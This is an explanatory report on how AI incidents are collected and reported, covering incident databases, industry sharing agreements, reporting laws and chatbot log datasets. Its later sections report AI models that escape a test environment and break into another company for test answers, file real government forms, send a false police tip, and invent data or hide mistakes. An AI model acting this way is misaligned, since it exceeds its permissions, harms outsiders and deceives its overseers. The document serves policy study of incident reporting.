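Newspapers report many of the harms AI systems cause, so anyone can start a list without help from the companies involved. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began one in late 2018. In the NIST talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), McGregor recalls starting with "a humble spreadsheet". It grew into the AI Incident Database, whose incident numbers passed 1,600 in the summer of 2026.

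### Press reports as seed data

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) states that the AI Incident Database already contained over 1,000 reports from newspapers, trade magazines and academic journals before the public could submit any. Some came from people who had been keeping their own lists, including Catherine Olsson in the technology industry, Patrick Hall in legal practice and Charlie Pownall in reputation management.

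Readers could find these articles elsewhere, just as they could find most of the security flaws listed in MITRE's first draft of CVE. The database gave each event a number that linked all the reports on it, and let readers search the reports' full text. Someone planning a translation feature could search for "translate" and find 40 reports. Some described how police arrested a man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

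McGregor also copied CVE's modest scope. At first, incidents had numbers but no titles, because the companies and non-profits in the Partnership on AI, which sponsored the project, would have struggled to agree on wording. Other organisations could add their own classifications.

The AI Incident Database rewards contributors with a public leaderboard, but few people contribute regularly. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 4,932 reports from 123 named people and another 934 from anonymous contributors by spring 2026. The leaderboard credits the database's lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports and 902 new incidents, more than half of each total.

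Press reports attracted many readers to the AI Incident Database (AIID) but few contributors, so it still grows mainly through its editors' work. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports over 400,000 users in 2025, or about 3,250 for each person who has ever contributed under their own name. The database's popularity has also made it more expensive to run. In November 2025, users downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. Hosting costs jumped the next month, and McGregor began looking for corporate sponsors.

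### From article to incident

Anyone can submit a link to a public document. Most contributors send articles they happen to have read, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search foreign news. An editor then decides whether the article describes an incident, which the database defines as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" involving an AI system.

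Many submissions describe a danger rather than an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) reports that a backlog of these had built up, and proposes a second category, "issues", for risks that have not yet harmed anyone.

If a submission qualifies, the editor adds it to an existing incident or gives it a new incident number. Incident 3, for example, covers both crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and had 18 reports by late 2020. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would suggest which existing incident a new report belongs to.

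Some events are hard to divide into separate incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database gives the scandal one incident number, although each family's losses could count as a separate incident. A popular chatbot can make the same mistake with thousands of people, and the database's editors call such close repeats "variants" of a known incident.

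Finally, people or software classify the incident. One scheme, from CSET at Georgetown University, records the kind of harm. Another records the likely technical causes and marks each as known or possible. Classifying incidents by hand is slow, and when the database had over 750 incidents, 214 had a CSET classification and 188 had a technical one. Researchers now use a language model to classify every incident, and the MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

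The database had over 300 incidents in late 2022 and 1,460 in spring 2026. Its editors had reached incident number 1618 by the end of July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that needs no contributors. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The models then classify each article separately, and each event takes the most common label among its articles.

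The software next compares a summary of the event with the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether any of them describes the same event. If none does, the software adds a new entry to the monitor.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Links that people submit | News articles, collected automatically |
| Who decides what counts | Human editors | Language models |
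| Near misses | Incidents | Hazards |
| Later articles | Editors can add them at any time | Added for four days, then likely to become a new entry |
| Size in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The OECD monitor's total was about ten times the AI Incident Database's, but the two count incidents differently. The two Boeing crashes happened more than four months apart, and news about their causes continued for years. The AI Incident Database groups both crashes and all the later coverage under incident 3. Under the OECD's rules, each new wave of coverage would enter as a separate event, and only the comparison of summaries could join it to the earlier ones. The OECD warns that articles published after the four-day window are likely to end up as separate events.

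The software can also combine unrelated stories into one entry. In September 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) had about 17,000 entries. One covered both a security breach by OpenAI's agents and a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The monitor also listed hazards that involved no event that could have hurt anyone, such as a bank chief's speech about job losses and an argument over whether AI would make Bitcoin crash.

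Mengesha and colleagues tested how these differences affect incident counts by searching both sources for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it.

| | Matches in 2024 | Matches in 2025 | Individual cases among the 2025 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 3 |

For 2025, the monitor had over six times as many matches as the database but half as many individual cases. Many of the monitor's entries were duplicates, and others were general articles about how chatbots respond to people in distress. The database's matches were all individual cases except for three safety tests and three entries that summarised a wider problem. Adding the two sources together would count some deaths twice, since both rely on much of the same news.

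### What the press leaves out

An event has to pass six stages before it appears in either source. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell someone who will publish it. The database must then find the report and accept it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the losses multiply. Suppose one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each stage and another has a 50% chance. About 53% (0.9⁶) of the first kind would reach the database, compared with 1.6% (0.5⁶) of the second. If the two harms were equally common, the first would appear about 34 times as often.

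Public sources seldom record near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts them, and its Incident 8 concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, but people saw those cars on public streets. When a company's engineers stop a faulty system before it harms anyone, journalists usually have nothing to see. Failures inside companies become public only if someone reveals them, as happened in 2026 when an AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it.

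Coverage also depends on where an event happens and the language of the reports. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents the editors added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. A similar search might find as many in other small countries.

News reports rarely explain why a system failed. A journalist usually cannot learn which version of a model was running or how the company had set it up. Several reports about crashes of the same car model may lack the technical detail to show whether the crashes had the same cause. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) finds that existing collections lack robust ways to gather technical information. Even the developer may not know the cause if it kept no usage logs or if a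 customer had modified the system. Without technical information, an engineer can learn from an incident database what might go wrong and still not know how to prevent it.

### Why the count rises

As with reports of side effects, a rising count may reflect wider use or more attention rather than greater danger. Atherton warns readers not to use clusters such as Kosovo's to measure how often harm occurs. The editors added 148 incident numbers in those three months, compared with 109 in the previous three, and the search in Kosovo probably explains much of the increase. They also keep adding old events, which changes the totals for past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* points out.

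The chatbot cases show that incident counts can be a poor measure of risk. Between 2024 and 2025, matches rose sixfold in the database and almost tenfold in the monitor. Mengesha and colleagues then estimated how many conversations with chatbots involved signs of suicidal planning, using OpenAI's figures on how often users show such signs and how well its models respond. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million and 4 million of them. The estimated number of bad responses therefore rose by two-thirds, while the share of these conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%.

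These estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots and users behave like OpenAI's. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two, they found a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling. They found a 10% probability that harm per conversation was rising, and the direction was unclear in the remaining cases.

Self-driving cars allow a more direct check on what public sources miss. Companies that test them in California must report every collision to the state within ten days, whether or not the press covers it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never recorded more than 4 incidents a month.

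A lower count is to be expected, since many collisions are too minor to make the news. But the two series hardly rose and fell together either. Their correlation was 0.12, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers also used each source to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

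(0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06

For self-driving cars, the database shows what kinds of accident happen but is almost useless for telling whether accidents are becoming more frequent. It is hard to repeat this comparison with official records for most other uses of AI, because no similar records exist.

Newspapers still treat the database as a source of trends. In early 2026 its blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The OECD partly adjusts for media attention by comparing incidents with all news about AI. Relative to that news, incidents have become less prominent, even though people hear about them more often.

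### Why companies and governments stayed out

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections and share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (June 2026), McGregor acknowledged that this had not happened and offered an explanation for each group.

Companies know the most about their own failures, but a written record of harm can help people sue them. A plaintiff in a product-liability case has to show that a product caused harm, and can demand the company's internal documents through discovery. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies therefore collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents.

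Governments have collected data on software flaws for decades, and companies generally accept that this helps everyone. Collecting data on harm is politically harder because it can increase the liability of powerful companies, which gives them reason to oppose it. The US consumer safety regulator had to fight for its authority to publish reports of dangerous products, and companies still contest that authority. Software has never had a comparable system for reporting harm.

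McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. Governments should begin with security incidents, label them clearly as such, and extend the collection to other harms once they have the staff and experience. Recent reporting laws cover only the most serious cases.

### Objections to this advice

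A register that began with security incidents would leave out most of what the AI Incident Database now records. Of the 148 incidents from May to July 2026, Atherton places 11, or 7%, in a group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The rest include voice-cloning scams, fake sexual images of schoolchildren, robotaxi accidents and the wrongful arrest of a Maryland woman after a facial recognition search.

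In a talk at NIST, McGregor suggested a broader definition, under which misuse is a security incident if the company's model was not supposed to carry out the request. Even if every scam, piece of political deception and sexual image in the batch met that test, the register would omit 73 of the 148 incidents, including the arrest and the robotaxi accidents. The editors' interests affect these proportions, but many of the people harmed would still have to wait for the second stage.

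That stage might also be difficult to reach. McGregor and Kathrin Grosse have themselves warned that security methods are poorly suited to other kinds of incident, and a register built for security would have forms, staff and secrecy rules suited to security. Governments could instead start with the AI systems they use. McGregor noted in his talk that governments have their own interest in recording those systems' accidents and failures. They would not need companies' permission to do so.

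The advice to companies could make individual products safer, but it would not produce a shared dataset, so companies would learn only from their own failures and repeat each other's. Involving lawyers may also protect the records less than companies hope, because American courts generally shield confidential communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. Plaintiffs can already demand ordinary complaints and bug reports.

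Liability can be a reason to keep good records. A company accused of selling a dangerous product may need to prove that it looked for problems and fixed them. McGregor makes part of this argument, telling companies' lawyers that AI products are broadly getting safer and that incident records are the best way to show it. As public lists of incidents grow, companies also find it harder to claim they didn't know about a danger. McGregor wrote in 2020 that once people share a list of bad outcomes, nobody can "proceed in ignorance of harms". But the liability argument will persuade only companies that intend to act on what they record, because a document showing that a company knew of a danger and did nothing about it is among the most damaging evidence a plaintiff can find.

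## Can confidential exchanges and reporting laws bring in what AI companies know?

AI companies see failures that the news never reports. They know what their models do in testing, which tricks get past their safeguards and what their customers complain about. Six of the largest have agreed to share some of this with one another in confidence, and lawmakers in the United States and Europe now require companies to report the worst incidents. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, but California's reporting law did not cover the attack.

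### An exchange with six members

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information about the most advanced AI models. The pilot has six members, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anything they share must fall into one of three categories:

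- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a model's safeguards
- threats from people who try to gain access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously

Members may use what they receive for nine safety or security purposes, including testing their own models, building safeguards and planning for incidents. So a company may not use a rival's warning to make its product more attractive in other ways. The nine purposes do not include informing the public or a regulator.

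The Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and reports that the shared information led to safety and security improvements at member companies and helped produce resources for dealing with misuse. But its May 2026 brief does not give the number of items shared or the number of companies that sent them. The number of senders is especially important because most members of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the US government's exchange of cyberattack data, sent nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already said that the details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear.

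In the model of a closed exchange, a company joins when *s* + *a*·*n* ≥ *c*. Here *n*, the number of other members, cannot exceed 5. If contributing costs 10 and brings no private benefit, each member's information must be worth at least 2 to each of the others, four times as much as in the earlier example of 50 firms. That is plausible for companies whose products have hundreds of millions of users, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on another. But such a small exchange is fragile. If each member's information is worth 2.2, a member of the full group receives 11. If one company leaves, the others receive only 8.8, which is less than the cost of contributing, so they have a reason to leave too.

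The model also assumes that a company that sends nothing receives nothing. The Forum's brief does not mention a minimum contribution, but six companies can enforce one informally. Suppose a company loses 10 a month by sending information and gains 20 a month from what the others send. If it stops sending, it is 10 a month better off until the others notice and cut it off, and then 10 a month worse off than if it had kept contributing. If they notice after three months, its gain is gone by the end of the sixth. In a group of several hundred companies, the others might never notice.

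Anonymity is much harder to provide in such a small group. A reader of an unsigned report can rule out their own company, which leaves five, and one detail about the product may identify the sender. Members instead have to rely on the rules about how shared information may be used, and on the Forum's legal arrangements for protecting intellectual property and complying with competition law. They are therefore probably more willing to share a jailbreak that an outsider invented than a mistake by their own engineers.

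The Forum plans to admit other developers and is exploring exchanges with governments. More members would make senders harder to identify but would also make it easier for a company to read without contributing.

### The breach at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. They had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Nobody appears to have told them to do this. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it several weeks later, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026).

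Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Only California's SB 53 was in force at the time. It gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

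All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI applied this definition to the breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The definition has four categories, and three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it could only fall into the fourth category, which has three conditions.

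First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models got around their restrictions, but the public accounts do not show whether the models tried to hide it. They may simply have used every means they could find to complete the task.

Second, the deception must not have happened in a test designed to produce it. The models were being tested, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking within a controlled environment, not to see whether the models would attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition.

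The third condition, which they consider the hardest to meet, is that the incident must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The breach showed that the models could carry out a complicated attack by themselves. But most improvements in AI also increase the harm it could do, and this attack came nowhere near killing dozens of people.

A company has to report only if all three conditions hold. Suppose its lawyers think each has a 70% chance of applying. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three apply is 0.7³, or 34%, so the lawyers could reasonably conclude that no report is due. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the definition is circular. Officials often need the details of an incident to judge whether it involved deception or greater risk, but under the law they get those details only after someone has decided that it did.

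California officials said the breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called this gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Even a mandatory report would not have revealed much, because the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still wanted to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the attack and whether its models had done anything similar before. They recommend giving regulators the power to adjust the definition and investigate. A company still dealing with an incident could send a short notice first and a full report later.

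In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

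It will take longer to learn how many reports SB 53 produces, because the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to compile an anonymised summary every year only from January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, urges California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Since working on the study, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

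### Reports to Brussels and Washington

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed a broader duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the breach. GovAI, a research organisation, objects that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The authorities might therefore know what went wrong at one company while its competitors make the same mistake.

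The US government became more involved in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one. A White House task force then announced that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and asked a senior defence official to design a process for doing so. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these events and the guidance that the federal agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published the day after the task force's first formal meeting.

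The guidance defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Attacks in which an outsider tricks the agent do not count, because the outsider is the main cause. The agencies also want to hear about near misses and advise developers to preserve evidence, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

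The breach at Hugging Face fits this definition much better than it fits California's, because the models left an environment that OpenAI had built to confine them, and nobody has to prove deception or estimate the risk of a catastrophe to apply it. But the agencies' practices are voluntary.

Other governments are considering making incident reporting compulsory. On 10 November, Australia's government announced plans to make developers of the most advanced models report incidents rapidly, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. Eight days later, a British parliamentary committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as a gap in the UK's rules (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026, *Guardrails for growth*).

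### SAFE

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, a group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect reports in confidence and turn recurring failures into advice for everyone. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits the draft to members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Red Hat, Hugging Face, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The alliance was then one week old and had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

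Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would have to report. They include an AI system entering another organisation's systems without authorisation, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses. A company would have to report such an event even if its model had mistaken a real system for a simulated one, since "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

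Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give the proposed deadlines.

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warn the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers if their data may have been exposed |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary account, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

Members would also have to keep evidence, such as the agent's instructions, the steps it took, the tools it used and its permissions. The draft names nine kinds of evidence in all, including records of when a person approved an action, according to *what the evidence list actually defines* by the AI company TinyFish. No single company or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings, and government agencies could take part only as observers.

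The drafters modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it captures everything the agent does. But NASA's system relies on people's own accounts rather than on flight recorders, and pilots decide whether to report. Under SAFE, the employer would decide, as it does on the railways.

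SAFE also has no safe harbour like the protection pilots receive. The draft states that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights", as quoted in TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*. Someone suing a company could therefore demand the evidence it had kept under SAFE.

The drafters expect companies to take part anyway, because security companies already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But security companies mostly share data about attackers, and the flaws they sent to CVE were in other companies' software. SAFE would ask companies to describe their own failures. Few AIS members shared even information about attackers, despite legal protection.

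It is also unclear what a company would gain by reporting. SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for anyone to use, so a company that reported nothing would benefit just as much. SAFE might overcome this problem if customers or insurers began to require membership, the way buyers of security software came to look for CVE names.

Victims have a stronger reason to report, and SAFE would be open to them. Hugging Face helped write the draft after OpenAI's models attacked the company. But a victim sees only what an agent did to its systems, and usually cannot tell what instructions the agent had or even which company was running it. GovAI therefore recommends making it easier to trace agents to their operators.

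The drafters have commercial interests as well. Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products, and Hugging Face and Red Hat benefit when people use models with openly available weights. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* calls such models "foundational to secure AI". A record of failures at companies that keep their models closed would support the case for open models, although SAFE's rules would apply equally to open and closed models.

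OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it published the draft. In September, the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments. The same month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning their own safety standards body and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

The table compares how each scheme would have treated the breach.

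| Scheme | Compulsory? | Would it cover the breach? | Who would receive the information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | No | Probably, as a finding about hacking or autonomy | The other five members |
| SB 53 | Yes | No, according to state officials | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU AI Act | Yes | OpenAI notified the authorities | EU authorities |
| US federal practices | No | Very likely | NIST, the NSA and CISA |
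| SAFE draft | For members only | Yes, if OpenAI were a member | SAFE and Hugging Face, then possibly the public |

### Incidents that companies do not notice

A company can report only what it knows about. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months, though for most of that time nobody at Anthropic knew what had happened. OpenAI also did not know about its models' attack until it heard from the victim.

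SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. A company that rarely checks what its agents have done could therefore obey the law while reporting very little, and a more careful competitor would appear to have more incidents. A shorter deadline would not help, but GovAI recommends specifying which records developers must keep, so that an investigator could at least find out later what the developer had missed.

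### Voluntary reports after the breach

Since July, companies have disclosed far more than the law required. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of worrying behaviour by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains how it will investigate and disclose such cases. According to Wheatley, the incidents happened over six months while the models were still in development, and included agents that invented data, hid mistakes and moved files onto the public internet without permission. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that other AI companies followed OpenAI with accounts of their own.

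These accounts show that companies will sometimes publish embarrassing information without a safe harbour. But they appeared while the breach was still in the news, and companies may publish less once attention fades. Each company also chooses which cases to publish, so OpenAI's six reports cannot show whether its models misbehave more often than those of a company that published two or none.

### The case against broad duties

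The Frontier Model Forum accepts that some incidents should be reported to governments, but it wants narrow definitions tied to specific harms. It argues that companies will share less with one another if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report. It also warns that vague rules would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, and that short deadlines would produce unreliable reports.

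Broader duties would bind the Forum's members, so they have an obvious interest in this conclusion. The worry about sharing is still reasonable, because a company might hesitate to tell its rivals about a possible weakness if doing so also set a deadline for reporting it to a regulator. However, this problem arises only when sharing itself creates the duty. If a company must report an attack whether or not it has told the Forum, it cannot avoid the report by keeping the attack from the Forum. Lawmakers could also exempt information that a company learns only through an exchange.

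The Forum's brief cites no case in which a reporting duty reduced sharing. SB 53 had been in force for over four months when the Forum called its own results promising, but this is only weak evidence against its argument because SB 53 covers so few incidents.

Whether a large number of reports is a problem depends on who reads them. NASA has analysts to sort the reports it receives from pilots, while NIST fell far behind on the National Vulnerability Database. A regulator with a small staff has good reason to start with a narrow reporting duty. Arnold and Llerena's two-stage report would address most of the Forum's concern about deadlines.

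Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a similar case in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). He expects that the information produced by sweeping requirements would not be very useful, and says a policy that exposed companies to lawsuits would have little chance of adoption. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, replies that a company that took part and acted on what it learned could use its records in court to show it had behaved reasonably.

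### Companies that would never volunteer

Voluntary schemes attract the companies most willing to be open, which may not be the ones with the most incidents. Suppose five careful developers join an exchange and have 2 incidents a year each, while five careless ones stay out and have 10 each. Even if every member reports everything, the exchange learns of only 10 of the 60 incidents. An estimate for the whole industry based on its members would be 2 incidents a year per developer, when the true average is 6.

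Some important developers are already missing from the Forum's six-member pilot, which includes neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any Chinese company. McGregor, of the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. This gives careful companies a selfish reason to support compulsory reporting. Arnold and Llerena add that a company which discloses an incident voluntarily attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. OpenAI had already disclosed its breach when it asked for a stricter law, which would put the same burden on its competitors.

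*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, suggests keeping developers in a voluntary scheme by having them pay a deposit when they join and returning it in instalments if they take part in good faith. Suppose membership costs a company 10 a year and brings it information worth 8. The company would normally leave, but if it also gets back 3 of its deposit each year, staying is worth 11. Nobody has to subsidise the scheme, because the refunds are the company's own money. The deposit would not bring in companies that refuse to join, and it might put some of them off.

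### Where to draw the line

Jeanmarie suggests combining the two approaches. Companies would have to report events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and could choose whether to report near misses and operational failures. Wei and Heim also discuss voluntary channels alongside compulsory thresholds. But reporting the breach at Hugging Face would probably have been voluntary under Jeanmarie's proposal. The models had broken into a real company, so it was more than a near miss, but it killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure.

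Lawmakers could include such cases by adopting a test like SAFE's. A company can usually establish whether its agent entered someone else's system without permission long before it knows whether the agent was deceptive or how relevant the event is to the risk of a catastrophe. Such a test would still leave out serious failures that stay inside a company. GovAI wants to cover these by extending the reporting duty to near misses and to models in training, testing or internal use. It would also pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

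Someone would need to check that companies obey a broader duty. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors are allowed to examine a company's internal records, they could compare those records with the reports it has filed, as drug inspectors do with complaint files. But they would have little to compare if the company had kept no record of what its agents did.

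## How can records of model behaviour be gathered and shared?

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. WildChat, one of the largest public collections of chatbot conversations, took almost 13 months to gather 2.6 million exchanges, while ChatGPT was receiving that many messages every 91 seconds.

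The cold start problem here is one of access. When the Yellow Card scheme began, the records it needed did not exist, whereas AI companies already hold enormous usage logs and outsiders hold very few. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes outsiders' lack of access to competition and to companies treating the data as their property.

### What a log contains

A chat log can be very simple. Each record in LMSYS-Chat-1M has an ID number, the model's name, the text of the conversation, its language and the output of a program that flags harmful content. WildChat adds the time, the user's country and state, some browser details and a code that stands for the user's IP address.

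An agent's log has to contain more, because an agent also acts. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of programmers' sessions with coding agents, records the user's requests, the agent's replies, each file it edited, and each command it ran with its output. Its almost 18,000 sessions contain 11.6 million logged events, about 640 per session, and a log of only the agent's final messages would omit nearly all of them.

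### Free chatbots in return for conversations

In 2023, two groups of researchers collected conversations without relying on the companies by running their own chatbots. Like Maury with his charts, they offered something people wanted in return. Visitors could use the models for free and without an account if they let the researchers publish their conversations.

Zheng and colleagues collected LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations with 25 models, between April and August 2023 from a website that included Chatbot Arena. The conversations came from about 210,000 internet addresses, and visitors consented by accepting the terms of use. The researchers tried to remove conversations containing personal details but kept harmful ones so that others could study them. Their flagging program marked about 5% of the conversations.

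To build the WildChat dataset, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities paid OpenAI for access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and used them to run two chatbots on Hugging Face. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes how visitors first accepted terms on data collection, then confirmed in a second window that the researchers could publish their data. The first full release had 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. Software removed names, telephone numbers and other personal details in ten languages.

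Neither project needed a critical mass, because each visitor got the whole benefit immediately, however small the dataset was. But the researchers had to keep paying, and they suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 to save money.

Free access also attracted unusual users. Many visitors to the LMSYS site came to test models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that these sessions contain many hostile and explicit prompts, especially near the start. Almost half the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, from the model family the site offered by default. WildChat has many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and over 10% of its users' messages were marked toxic by at least one of two flagging programs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid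 on a site that required registration.

WildChat kept growing until July 2025. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that it reached about 4.8 million conversations, of which the public version contains 3.2 million. A filter for toxic content removed the other third, which protects readers but also excludes many of the conversations that a safety researcher would most want to see.

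### Shared links and donated histories

Newer collections use conversations that people had with commercial chatbots. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through links. It keeps features that plain text loses, such as a chatbot's citations. *AICompanionBench* (2026) extracted 43,851 snippets of conversation with the companion chatbot Replika from screenshots on Reddit. These methods cost little, but people tend to post exchanges that are funny, alarming or impressive.

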